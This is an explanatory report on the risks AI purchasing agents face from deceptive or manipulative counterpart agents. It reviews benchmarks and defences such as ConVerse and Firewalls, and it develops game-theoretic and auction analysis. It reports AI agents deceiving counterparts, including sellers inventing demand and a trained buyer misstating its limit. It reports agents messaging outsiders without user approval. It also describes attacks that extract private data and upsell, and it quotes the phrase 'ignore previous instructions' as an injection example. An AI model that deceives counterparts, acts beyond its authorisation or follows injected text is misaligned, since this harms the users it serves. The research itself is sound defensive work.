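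The sellers had no emotional instructions. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, making nine pairings that each negotiated over 20 items. Buyers using evolved strategies obtained the largest price reductions in all nine. Constant anger or disgust often helped too. Constant emotions had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a seller, but the evolved strategies still lowered its prices. In a separate check, average savings rose from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five.

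In this experiment the buyer applies the pressure, so the seller corresponds to the user's agent in the sensor purchase. The study doesn't show how much of the saving came from emotion alone, because an angry buyer may also name lower prices. The researchers also tested each strategy against the same sellers they had used to develop it.

Long and colleagues report that sellers also applied pressure. Some threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about demand, similar to the sensor seller's remark about other buyers. The researchers attribute these tactics to the evolutionary process, but that process shaped only the buyers, so the sellers seem to have come up with the tactics unprompted.

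### First prices and first offers

A seller can also gain an advantage by naming a price first. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. Across 123 agreed sales of a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either agent had proposed and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price.

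The agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but they used this knowledge poorly. When only the seller received a summary of the buyer's priorities, the seller's average result fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller had used the information mainly to accommodate the buyer.

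The experiment is evidence of weak bargaining, since nobody in it was trying to manipulate anyone. The agents also chose their own opening prices, so the correlation doesn't prove that the first price caused the final one. But it suggests that a counterpart that knows about the pattern could easily exploit it. If the sensor seller would accept $9 and opens at $10.40, the agent may haggle over a few cents around $10.40 and treat the result as a success.

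Arriving first can help a seller as much as naming a price first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The winning proposal doesn't have to contain anything false or even persuasive. A seller's agent that answers within a second could beat a better supplier that takes a minute, and a defence that examines only the text of the offer would not detect the problem.

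### Offers that stretch the request

Framing works best when the user's request is loose. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested this with an assistant that plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 fictional users. The assistant has to talk with an outside agent that offers services and may be hostile. In 611 of the benchmark's 864 attacks, the outside agent tries to extract private information. In the other 253, it tries to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes, and about 61% of these are attempts at upselling.

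In one of these, the user wants a home with an office, a workshop and family features, within a budget. The outside agent proposes a house near the top of the budget, adds a premium management service and luxury travel services, and describes the package as suitable for "tech professionals". The house and the services may be real and correctly priced, but the agent manipulates the user by making the extras seem part of the original request. A sensor seller could do the same by adding a calibration plan to the order and describing it as normal for industrial buyers.

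The researchers ran the benchmark on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks in the second group succeeded between 2% and 60% of the time, so at least one 2025 model resisted almost all of them. This range doesn't measure upselling alone, because the group also includes attempts to cancel the user's appointments and send harmful emails in the user's name. Attempts to extract private information succeeded more often, between 37% and 88% of the time, and the more capable models gave away more. Gomaa and colleagues think this is because the outside agent always has a plausible reason for asking. For example, it might ask about a couple's retirement plans to find them a suitable house.

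### What training can improve

The trained buyer in Liu and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that training can make an agent a tougher negotiator. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Their model practised on 802 products and was scored only by R. It soon learned to open with very low offers, and for a while sellers kept walking away. Then it learned to concede when necessary, and later to open low again without driving the seller away.

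With a budget of $56 for one product, the untrained model opened at $50 and then raised its offer to the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and paid $30. Training also reduced how often the model exceeded its budget, from 10.35% to 0.10%. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which was not used in training, the trained model scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, although the trained model closed fewer deals.

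It is less clear that training made the model harder to manipulate. The trained buyer scored higher than the other models against every hostile persona, but its starting score was also higher. Begging lowered its score by 0.071, more than three times the drop for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Insults lowered both models' scores by nearly the same amount, which was about a third of the trained buyer's score and more than two-thirds of GPT-5.4's. Much of the trained buyer's advantage therefore came from better bargaining in general.

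The score also depends on the price and not on what the seller delivers, so in the sensor purchase the buyer would get the same reward for worthless sensors at $10.40 as for genuine ones. Training on such a score can't teach an agent when to doubt a claim about quality. It can also teach the agent to mislead the other side. In the $56 example, the trained buyer told the seller that it could go no higher than $30.

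Developers could build simulations in which some sellers lie, and score the buying agent on the goods it receives. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose similar training for permissions, using pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised. Such training could teach an agent to treat a quoted approval as the sender's claim, and to give little weight to urgency it can't confirm.

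Clearer information from the user helps even without training. In one of their tests, with 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had seen no previous requests, and 7.0% after it had seen the colleague make legitimate ones. Compliance fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%.

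In another test, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unapproved request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The buyer's agent might also do better if the user told it that a seller can't speak for the purchasing department.

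Such improvements can be worth a lot of money. Suppose one in five offers from unknown sellers is for worthless sensors, and the agent accepts every genuine offer and a fraction b of the worthless ones. Compared with always buying from the known supplier, the user's average result per offer is

0.8 × $300 − 0.2 × b × $5,200 = $240 − $1,040b

If the agent accepts half of the worthless offers, the user loses $280 per offer on average. If better training reduces that share to one in ten, the user gains an average of $136 per offer. A company that makes many small purchases might reasonably be satisfied with that, even though each mistake still costs $5,200.

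But b depends on what the sellers write as well as on the model, and a dishonest seller can keep revising a message until it works, as the attacker in the email tests did. A low rate measured on last year's sellers therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate with the next seller. Training also can't reduce b to zero without making the user miss some genuine offers, because a dishonest seller can send exactly the message an honest one would send. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cover this case with a theorem.

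## Why no policy can tell a true claim from an identical false one

Suppose the buyer's agent receives the same message from the new seller on two days. The message says the sensors meet the required standard, which is true on one day, but on the other the sensors are worthless. If everything else the agent can see is also the same, it has no basis for accepting one offer and refusing the other.

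### The indistinguishability theorem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this formally. Let w be the true state of the world when the agent decides, including whether the sensors are any good. The agent can't see w itself. It sees an observation

O(w) = (z, u)

where z is the evidence it has verified and u is everything it has read but not verified. The observation covers all that the agent has to go on, including its memory, the earlier conversation and the results of any checks. A policy π gives, for each observation o, the probability π(o, a) that the agent takes action a.

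Now let a be the order to the new seller, and take two states that meet three conditions:

- The order is right in the honest state, w⁺, and wrong in the attack state, w⁻.
- An attacker can produce the unverified part of the observation in w⁻ by changing only inputs it controls, and nothing the agent has verified rules it out.
- The agent observes the same thing in both states, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

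Under these conditions, every policy satisfies

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the chance that the agent orders in the attack state, and the bracketed term is the chance that it refuses in the honest state.

Let o be the shared observation and let p = π(o, a). The agent orders with probability p in both states, so the two errors have probabilities p and 1 − p, which add up to 1.

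So at least one of the errors has probability 1/2 or more. If the agent always responds the same way to the same observation, p is either 0 or 1, and the agent is wrong every time in one of the two states.

The earlier non-interference proof used similar arithmetic, but it concerned an agent that had to ignore the difference between two messages. Here the agent may use everything it sees, but it sees the same thing in both states.

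An agent that refuses every stranger is always wrong in the honest state and never wrong in the attack state, so its overall error rate depends on how often each state occurs. The bound of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that an agent makes a mistake half the time.

Dishonest sellers may write a little differently from honest ones, which helps the agent for a while. Suppose 60% of dishonest sellers mention other waiting buyers and only 20% of honest sellers do. An agent that refuses every message with that remark accepts 40% of the dishonest offers and refuses 20% of the honest ones, so the two error rates add up to 0.6 instead of 1. But once dishonest sellers learn to leave the remark out, the agent accepts all of their offers and still refuses 20% of the honest ones. The error rates then add up to 1.2, which is worse than the total of 1 from tossing a coin.

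Some deployments may have no such pairs of states, and trustworthy evidence that distinguishes the two states eliminates a pair. In the sensor purchase, the pair exists as long as the agent has only the seller's word for the quality.

### How many of the messages must be true

The theorem doesn't determine which error the agent should risk. That depends on how bad each error would be and how often messages like this one are true.

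Let q be the share of true statements among all the messages that look exactly like the seller's. Compared with buying at the standing quote, accepting a true offer saves $300 and accepting a false one loses $5,200. The average result of accepting is therefore

300q − 5,200(1 − q) = 5,500q − 5,200

This is positive only if q is greater than 5,200/5,500, or about 94.5%, which is equivalent to the 5.5% limit on worthless deliveries given at the start. The table shows how the right answer changes with the sellers.

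| Dishonest sellers among 100 who send the message | Average result of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$245 | Accept |
| 5 | +$25 | Accept |
| 10 | −$250 | Refuse |
| 20 | −$800 | Refuse |

The message is identical in every row, so the agent can't work out which row applies by reading it more carefully. The answer depends on the other sellers.

The share that matters is also not the share of honest sellers in the market. Suppose 98% of sellers are honest, but only one honest seller in five can afford to charge $10.40, while every dishonest seller offers that price. Then the share of true messages at $10.40 is

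(0.98 × 0.2) / (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1) ≈ 90.7%

The agent should refuse, even though nearly all sellers are honest. If buyers' agents start to accept such offers, q can fall further, because dishonest sellers then have more reason to send them and software lets them do so with little effort.

Accepting only some of the offers helps the agent very little. If it knows q and accepts with probability p, its average result is p times the figure in the table, so the best p is always 0 or 1. If it has no idea what q is, it can accept with probability 300/5,500, which makes its expected loss about $284 in either state. An agent that always refuses loses $300 in the honest state, so the saving is small, and the user still loses $5,200 whenever the agent accepts a false offer.

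### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses. The seller's statement about the standard is cheap talk if nothing happens to the seller when it proves false. The price is not cheap talk if the seller has to honour it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the main results with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, thinks either is equally likely. It has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give Sally the one that suits her.

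If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job anyway because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco's best choice is then to give her the undemanding job whatever she says, so a high-ability Sally loses out because she can't prove she is telling the truth.

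The sensor purchase is like the case where Sally always wants the better-paid job. A seller wants the order whether or not its sensors meet the standard, so every seller will claim that they do. When too many of these claims are false, the agent should refuse to buy, and even an honest seller loses a $5,200 order.

Between these extremes, talk can be partly informative. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she wants Rayco to think it is 10 points higher than it is. Rayco can't believe an exact number, because she would always add to it. But it can believe a vaguer claim that she is above or below 30. Rayco then estimates her ability at 15 if she says "below" and at 65 if she says "above".

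An applicant at 29 wants Rayco to believe 39, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "below". An applicant at 31 wants it to believe 41, which is closer to 65, so she truthfully says "above". The applicant at 29 doesn't exaggerate because the only exaggeration available to her is too large. If Sally wanted Rayco to overestimate her by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work. Crawford and Sobel prove the general result that talk can carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

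A supplier that hopes for years of repeat orders might therefore give vague but useful answers about delivery times, but a stranger who plans to take one payment and disappear has no such reason to be truthful.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a rational listener can always treat cheap talk as meaningless, but they think this would be absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so q may be higher among human sellers than their incentives suggest. This may not hold for a seller's agent, whose honesty depends on how its owner trained and instructed it.

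### Missing evidence and poor judgement

An agent that reads the seller's message can always act as if it hadn't. So if it responds in the best possible way to what sellers actually do, it can't do worse on average than an agent that ignores messages. In symbols, let P(m) be the probability of message m, and let U(a | m) be the average result of action a when that message arrives. Then

Σ P(m) · maxₐ U(a | m) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(m) · U(a | m)

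The agent picks the best action for each message on the left side, and one action for all of them on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that chooses separately for each message could still choose the same action every time.

The user's losses therefore have two parts. The loss from missing evidence is how much worse the best possible reader of the messages does than a buyer who knows the truth. The loss from poor judgement is how much worse the actual agent does than that reader. The table gives both parts for the sensor purchase, in average dollars per offer, for an agent that always accepts and one that always refuses.

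| Share of messages that are true | Missing evidence | Poor judgement, if the agent always accepts | Poor judgement, if the agent always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $52 | $0 | $245 |
| 95% | $260 | $0 | $25 |
| 90% | $270 | $250 | $0 |
| 80% | $240 | $800 | $0 |

A better model can reduce the losses from poor judgement, in principle to zero, but not the losses from missing evidence, which remain even when the agent makes the best use of everything it sees. The user can detect some poor judgement without knowing q. Always buying from the known supplier yields $0 on this scale, so an agent with a negative long-run average would have done better to ignore the messages.

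Current models make this mistake. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks in which another model sent them advice. In ten tasks, the agent had to choose the best of several real online listings and avoid one that was a real scam. In the others, it had to choose a safe fix for a piece of code or find a safe download among dangerous websites. The adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer. Its advice was meant to help in one condition and to mislead in another.

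Without advice, the models completed about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. On the online listings, malicious advice lowered the completion rate by 46 percentage points.

The drop could occur even if the models judged well. An agent that can't tell good advisers from bad ones, but has reason to think most are good, should follow advice even though it will sometimes do worse as a result. On these averages, the models would gain overall from reading advice if more than about two-thirds of advisers were helpful. But the models could often recognise bad suggestions, and they still followed many of them. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average rating was below zero for malicious advice and above zero for helpful advice.

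Economists call a related failure credulity, which *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* describes as placing too much trust in a message despite knowing the sender's incentives.

Robinson and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the models. They added software that uses the model's own ratings to estimate how useful the adviser is, and weighs this against how well the model would do alone. When the advice was malicious, this helped the models get back to the performance they had without advice, and they kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but better reasoning should be able to remove the kind of loss malicious advice causes here.

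*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of missing evidence. In its game, a sender describes something such as a used car, and a receiver estimates its true qualities. The receiver can pay to check some of the claims. The researchers varied how much the receiver could verify for one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver.

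The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it could see the truth about everything the sender chose to disclose, less accurate when it could check only some claims, and least accurate when it could check none. Without checks, the sender lied and exaggerated much more, and the receiver wrongly rejected more true claims. The receiver was the same model throughout, so a change in its ability can't explain the decline. But this was only one sender-receiver pair, and a better receiver might have lost less accuracy.

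The main tournament, in which five models played each role, shows a different kind of poor judgement, about which claims are worth paying to check. In the smaller version of the game, the receivers all scored between 0.83 and 0.86 for accuracy, but their payoffs varied widely. GPT-5-mini and the older GPT-4.1-mini both scored 0.83, yet GPT-5-mini's average payoff was 0.56 and GPT-4.1-mini's was −0.20. Almost all of the difference came from checking, on which GPT-4.1-mini spent 1.03 and GPT-5-mini 0.28.

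This kind of judgement can also improve. Mahmud and colleagues added to Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt a summary of when the best receivers had checked claims. In the larger version of the game, the model's average payoff rose by 6.5%, mainly because it spent less on checks.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which studies when agents give in to a user who disagrees with them, separates sensitivity from response bias, or readiness to concede. For the seller's message, sensitivity is how well the agent distinguishes true claims from false ones, and response bias is how readily it accepts either. Greater sensitivity can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, while a change in response bias reduces one and increases the other. When a true message and a false one are identical, the agent can't tell them apart, so training it to be more suspicious can only change p. That can still save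 money if the agent has been accepting too often.

Sellers will also use better models to write their messages. In the tournament, Grok 4.1 Fast lied about checkable facts about as much as some other senders, but receivers caught it far less often. As dishonest sellers remove the remaining signs that a claim is false, more careful reading will no longer prevent the losses it once could have, because the evidence needed to detect the lie will be missing.

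The agent then needs evidence of a kind the seller can't write into the message. The missing-evidence column in the table gives the most the user should pay for a conclusive check. If 95% of the messages are true, the user should pay up to $260 per offer to find out whether the sensors work before ordering them.

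## Structured offers and fixed decision rules

Until the agent has such evidence, its developers can at least stop a persuasive message from making its judgement worse. The most thorough way is to take the decision away from the model. The seller fills in a structured offer, a form with fixed fields such as price, quantity and delivery date. Ordinary code computes a score from the fields and applies a rule written in advance to accept the offer, make a counteroffer or decline. No model has to form an opinion of the offer, as a quarantined model must when it answers yes or no.

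Organisations used structured offers and fixed decision rules to buy goods long before AI agents existed. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) defines a first-score auction as one in which the buyer announces a scoring rule and each seller bids a price and a quality. The highest-scoring seller wins and must supply what it bid. Many countries require buyers by law to use scoring auctions where quality matters, according to *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024).

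### A score for the sensor purchase

Suppose the form asks for the total price P in dollars, the delivery time d in days and the length of the warranty w in months. The user estimates that each day of waiting costs $15 and that each month of warranty is worth $10. The score is then

S = (6,000 − P) − 15d + 10w

Each point is worth $1 to the user. The table compares the two suppliers, adding delivery times and warranties to the prices given earlier.

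| | Known supplier | New seller |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | $5,500 | $5,200 |
| Delivery | 7 days | 14 days |
| Warranty | 12 months | 6 months |
| Points for price | 500 | 800 |
| Points for delivery | −105 | −210 |
| Points for warranty | 120 | 60 |
| Score | 515 | 650 |

The new seller is $300 cheaper, but slower delivery and a shorter warranty reduce its advantage to 135 points. The code then applies this rule:

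1. Decline any offer that isn't for 500 sensors, costs more than $6,000 or takes more than 30 days.
2. Accept an offer from a stranger if it scores at least 615, which is the known supplier's score plus a margin of 100 for the added risk.
3. If the score is between 400 and 615, counter once with the price that would raise it to 615.
4. Otherwise decline, and order from the known supplier.

The new seller scores 650, so the code accepts. If the same seller had asked $10.60 each, it would have scored 550, and the code would have countered at $10.47.

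The seller's remarks about other buyers and the purchasing department have no effect, because the form has no field for them and no model reads them. Let F(m) be the fields in message m, R the rule and A(m) the agent's action. Then A(m) = R(F(m)), so

if F(m) = F(m′), then A(m) = A(m′)

Under this rule, only the fields can affect the order, so non-interference holds for the rest of the message. It cannot hold for the whole message because the price has to affect the order.

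The thresholds come from the known supplier's quote, so an opening price can't anchor the code as it seemed to anchor the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' simulated car sales. Structuring what a model writes is not enough. The same researchers had some agents fill in a template before each offer, stating what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

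One weakness of the rule is that its counteroffer reveals the threshold. The new seller would earn $35 more by opening at $10.60 and accepting the counteroffer of $10.47 than by opening at $10.40. The margin for strangers also depends on a judgement of risk that no field can supply. At a price of $5,200, a margin of 100 points covers a risk of just under 2% that the sensors are worthless. Covering a 5% risk would require a margin of about 274 points, and the new seller's offer would then fall short.

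### Who fills in the fields

In one version of this design, the counterpart submits the fields itself. Agents on the exchange described in *LLM-X* (2026) send each offer as named fields, including the proposed terms and how long the offer is valid. Software checks every offer against a fixed format and rules such as deadlines before passing it on. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that a structured protocol raised the rate of successful negotiations from about 97% and 93% to 100% for the two models they tested. With 30 trials per condition, those differences amount to one or two negotiations.

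A structured offer form protects the decision only if no free text reaches the model alongside it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents act through structured calls, but one of those calls sends the opponent a written message, which a seller can use to pressure the buyer.

In the other version, the seller writes an ordinary message and a model extracts the fields. This works with sellers that don't support the form, but the model can make mistakes. Suppose the message quotes $10.40 each for orders above 5,000 units and $14 for smaller ones. If the model returns 10.40 for a smaller order, the code receives the wrong price in the right format. A seller could also cause this error on purpose by hiding an instruction in the message.

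Developers can limit this damage by having the code send the extracted terms back to the seller and pay only after the seller confirms them. A misread price then leads to a refused order instead of an unexpected bill. Confirmation doesn't protect against poor quality, because a dishonest seller will confirm that its sensors meet the standard even if they don't.

### The Firewalls experiments

The most detailed test of the extracting version comes from Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. They place a converter between a user's assistant and an outside agent. For each kind of task, such as planning a trip, a language model first studies harmless conversations and lists the fields that the task needs, with the permitted values or type of each. The lists in their experiments had between 112 and 217 fields. Each incoming message then goes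 through three steps:

1. A model converts the message into fields and values.
2. Ordinary code deletes any field that isn't on the list and any value of the wrong type or outside the permitted range.
3. Code replaces names with labels. Even a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`.

In one example, a travel agent quotes €145 a night for a four-star hotel, then asks who the traveller's employer is, saying corporate rates could save 15–20%. The code lets the price and star rating through but deletes the question and the remark about savings, because the list has no fields for them.

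A second firewall makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by replacing a home address with a region. The researchers tested both firewalls together on ConVerse, Gomaa and colleagues' benchmark of attacks by outside agents. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over travel, property and insurance.

| Model | Acting against the user's wishes, no firewalls | Acting against the user's wishes, both firewalls | Revealing private data, no firewalls | Revealing private data, both firewalls |
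|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9 | 1.0 | 37.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 | 60.4 | 3.4 | 84.7 | 10.2 |

The converter accounts for most of the reduction in the second column. On the travel tasks with GPT-5, it alone reduced the success rate of those attacks from 55.3% to 1.1%, while the other firewall alone reduced it only to 30.8%. In the tests behind the first two columns, the assistants' finished plans also received slightly higher ratings with the firewalls than without them.

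One of the attacks is much like the sensor seller's message. An outside agent offers a $485,000 house to a user with a $450,000 budget, predicts that its value will rise rapidly and mentions two other serious buyers. Without the firewalls, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended going ahead. With them, it received only the house's price and features, and asked for something within the budget. A simple price limit would also have stopped this purchase, so the example is little evidence of how well the firewalls handle bad offers within the budget.

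Abdelnabi and colleagues examined all the remaining failures and found that about three-quarters of the successful attacks on the user's wishes changed what the user bought, mostly in insurance. The outside agent proposed genuine products or add-ons that the user didn't need. These offers fitted the permitted fields, and the assistant chose them without any sales talk. This could happen because a model still made the decision. A formula that gave no points for add-ons would not have selected them.

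The benchmark is also limited because its outside agent was told to drop an attack after the assistant had resisted for a few turns, so the results don't show what a persistent seller could achieve by shaping its offers to fit the fields. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that security doesn't depend on the converting model being right, because the code in the second step catches its errors. This is true of an injected instruction, which has no field to go into, but not of a wrong price, because the code checks a value's type and range, not whether it is correct.

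They accept that a seller can enter false data, but leave this outside their threat model. They consider it ordinary fraud, which markets handle through legal liability, reputation and checks by the trading platform. They also concede that the firewall may make such fraud harder to spot, because the assistant has fewer reasons to suspect an invented offer once the sales talk is removed.

### How a seller can exploit the formula

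Even a seller who fills in every field truthfully can win a high score by choosing values that suit the formula better than they suit the user.

Suppose a third seller asks $5,600, which is more than the known supplier charges, and delivers in 14 days. It also offers a 60-month warranty. Its score is

(6,000 − 5,600) − 15 × 14 + 10 × 60 = 790

The code ranks this offer above the new seller's, which scores 650. The warranty does last 60 months, so the field is true. But the user must ship each faulty sensor abroad for inspection, which costs more than buying another one, so the warranty is worth nothing to them. Without those 600 points, the offer scores 190, which is 325 below the known supplier. The user pays $100 more than necessary, loses $105 to slower delivery and gives up a usable warranty worth $120.

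The developers could count no more than 24 months of any warranty. The third seller's score would then fall to 430, and the code would counter at $10.83 each. If the seller agreed, the offer would really be worth 375 points, so the user would still lose $140 compared with the known supplier. In general, a worthless value in one field can add at most

weight of the field × (highest value counted − lowest value counted)

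A cap of 24 months therefore limits the gain from a worthless warranty to $240. Giving no points for a stranger's warranty would remove the gain, but the code would then undervalue honest sellers with good warranties.

The form of the scoring formula also matters. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* lists several rules that buyers use in practice, including one that ranks offers by price divided by quality. If quality were measured by warranty length, a seller could raise the warranty from 12 months to 60, charge five times as much and keep the same score.

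Another argument for low weights does not depend on fraud. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* recounts a 1993 result by the economist Yeon-Koo Che. A buyer who rewards quality at its full value leaves extra profit to sellers that can produce it cheaply, so under common assumptions the best rule rewards quality less than it is worth.

A quality score is safer when it's based on something the seller doesn't write. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) analyses auctions in which each seller has a fixed, publicly known score based on facts such as past performance. Under some formulas, if price has a low enough weight, a seller with a poor record can't win at any price. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest checking numbers against a trusted reference and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris at €30 a night. Both methods help most with established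 sellers and standard goods. A new seller has no record, and a check for implausible numbers wouldn't flag a plausible price such as $10.40 for a sensor.

Sellers can also exploit terms that the form omits. The formula above doesn't include refunds, so a seller that refuses all refunds loses no points. If the price field doesn't have to include every charge, a seller can enter $5,200 and add $600 for handling. The user could require every seller to accept a standard contract that rules out further charges and sets the refund terms, but enforcing it against a distant stranger may cost more than the sensors.

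### The second-price auction

A well-chosen rule can remove the gain from one kind of lie. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For a purchase, the auction runs in reverse, so the seller with the lowest bid wins and receives the second-lowest bid.

Suppose it would cost the new seller c = $4,500 to supply the sensors. Let b be its bid and r the lowest bid from anyone else. Its profit is

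r − c if b < r, and 0 if b > r

The seller's bid determines whether it wins, but not how much it receives. It wants to win whenever r is above its cost and lose whenever r is below it, and bidding its cost of $4,500 achieves both. If the only rival bids $5,500, the seller receives $5,500 whether it bids $4,500 or $5,200, but a bid of $5,600 would lose a profitable order. If the rival bids $4,400, the seller could win by bidding $4,300, but would receive $4,400 for goods that cost it $4,500.

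Getting honest bids costs the user money. With only these two suppliers bidding, the user pays the new supplier $5,500 and saves nothing. The auction lowers the price only if a third supplier bids below $5,500.

The result also depends on the payment rule. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (2026) examines an auction that multiplies each bid by other factors to get a score and charges the winner one unit more than the best rival score. In its example, a bidder that values the prize at 800 scores 320 by bidding honestly and loses to a rival that scores 400. By bidding 1,100, it scores 440, pays 401 and gains 399. The auction could remove that gain by charging the winner the lowest bid that would have won, which here is 1,000.

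Even with the right payment rule, a model may not bid honestly. In Albayaydh and Zhao's test of an auction of this kind, one model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other bid close to its valuation but matched it in only 3.3% of trials. The item still went to the right bidder every time.

None of this establishes the quality of the sensors. The proof concerns the seller's own cost, which affects the buyer only through the price. If the auction ranks sellers on cost alone, it favours whoever spends least on the goods. Suppose a fraudulent seller can supply 500 worthless sensors for $200. Its best bid is its true cost of $200, which beats the new seller's truthful bid of $4,500, and the user pays $4,500 for the worthless sensors.

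### What a form leaves out

Tests by Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how much an agent can lose by following a simple rule in ordinary bargaining. They tested 13 models and three fixed rules, which moved a set percentage of the remaining distance towards the negotiator's limit with each offer. The best rule captured 38.7% of the available gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69.4%. In a simulation of 192 business deals, the strongest fixed rule earned $48,776 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592.

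Switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to the best fixed rule would therefore have cost about five times as much as the model lost to the counterpart's tone. This comparison somewhat understates how well code could do, because the rules were very simple. The negotiations also covered only price, and no seller could cheat on quality. Still, replacing a capable negotiator with a crude rule can lose more money than the manipulation it prevents.

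A form also can't fully represent offers that its designers did not foresee. A seller might have 450 sensors ready now and the rest next month, offer a more accurate model at the same price, or take $200 off the order if the user pays on delivery. A person would consider all of these, but the code declines the first and doesn't count the advantages of the others. Negotiators also trade concessions, such as accepting slower delivery for a longer warranty. The formula can compare two such packages once a seller has submitted them, but it doesn't help either side discover them.

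Descriptions of quality lose the most information, because no short list of fields covers what makes one product better than another. Replacing names with labels makes this worse, since an agent that sees a respected manufacturer's sensor only as `product_1` can't use the manufacturer's reputation. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their method to work best in areas such as travel and insurance, where designers can list most of the possible terms. They expect it to work less well for open-ended collaboration or writing code, because more of the content would have to be free text.

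Fixed rules therefore work well for repeat orders, standard parts with a manufacturer's part number, and hotel rooms or flights on a platform that guarantees the listing. For these purchases, the fields describe nearly everything the buyer cares about, and someone other than the seller can confirm the rest. Fixed rules work poorly for custom machinery, second-hand equipment and design work, because the buyer needs to read a description and ask questions before knowing what to compare.

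How well a fixed rule works for the sensor purchase depends on the sellers and the product. If both suppliers are authorised distributors of the same part, the form covers most of what matters, and the user loses little by letting code choose. If the new seller is unknown and the product is unbranded, the code can still compare price, delivery and warranty, but a high score is no evidence that the sensors work.

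## Limits on actions, payments and disclosures that hold whatever the message says

Developers can't write a rule that determines from a stranger's offer whether the sensors work, but they can limit the damage from a wrong decision by setting hard limits. These are bounds on the agent's actions, such as the $6,000 ceiling on the sensor order, that ordinary code enforces whatever the model concludes.

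The table lists the limits that developers can still enforce in the sensor purchase. Each limit works only if a certain condition holds, and none of them restricts every possible harm.

| Guarantee | Condition it needs | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes no action outside a permitted set | Every tool call goes through the check, and no message can enlarge the set | The harm from a permitted action taken for a bad reason |
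| Money goes only to an account from a trusted source | The platform authenticates the source, and outsiders can't alter the records that the check uses | Whether the account's owner delivers what it sold |
| Price, quantity and total stay under fixed caps | The code checks the full amount leaving the account and counts earlier orders | The value of the goods |
| The agent discloses no unrelated data | The agent can't read the data, or can't send it through any channel | Disclosure of data that the task requires |
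| The agent never states its highest acceptable price | The model that writes the replies doesn't know the price | What the seller works out from the replies |

### Permitted actions

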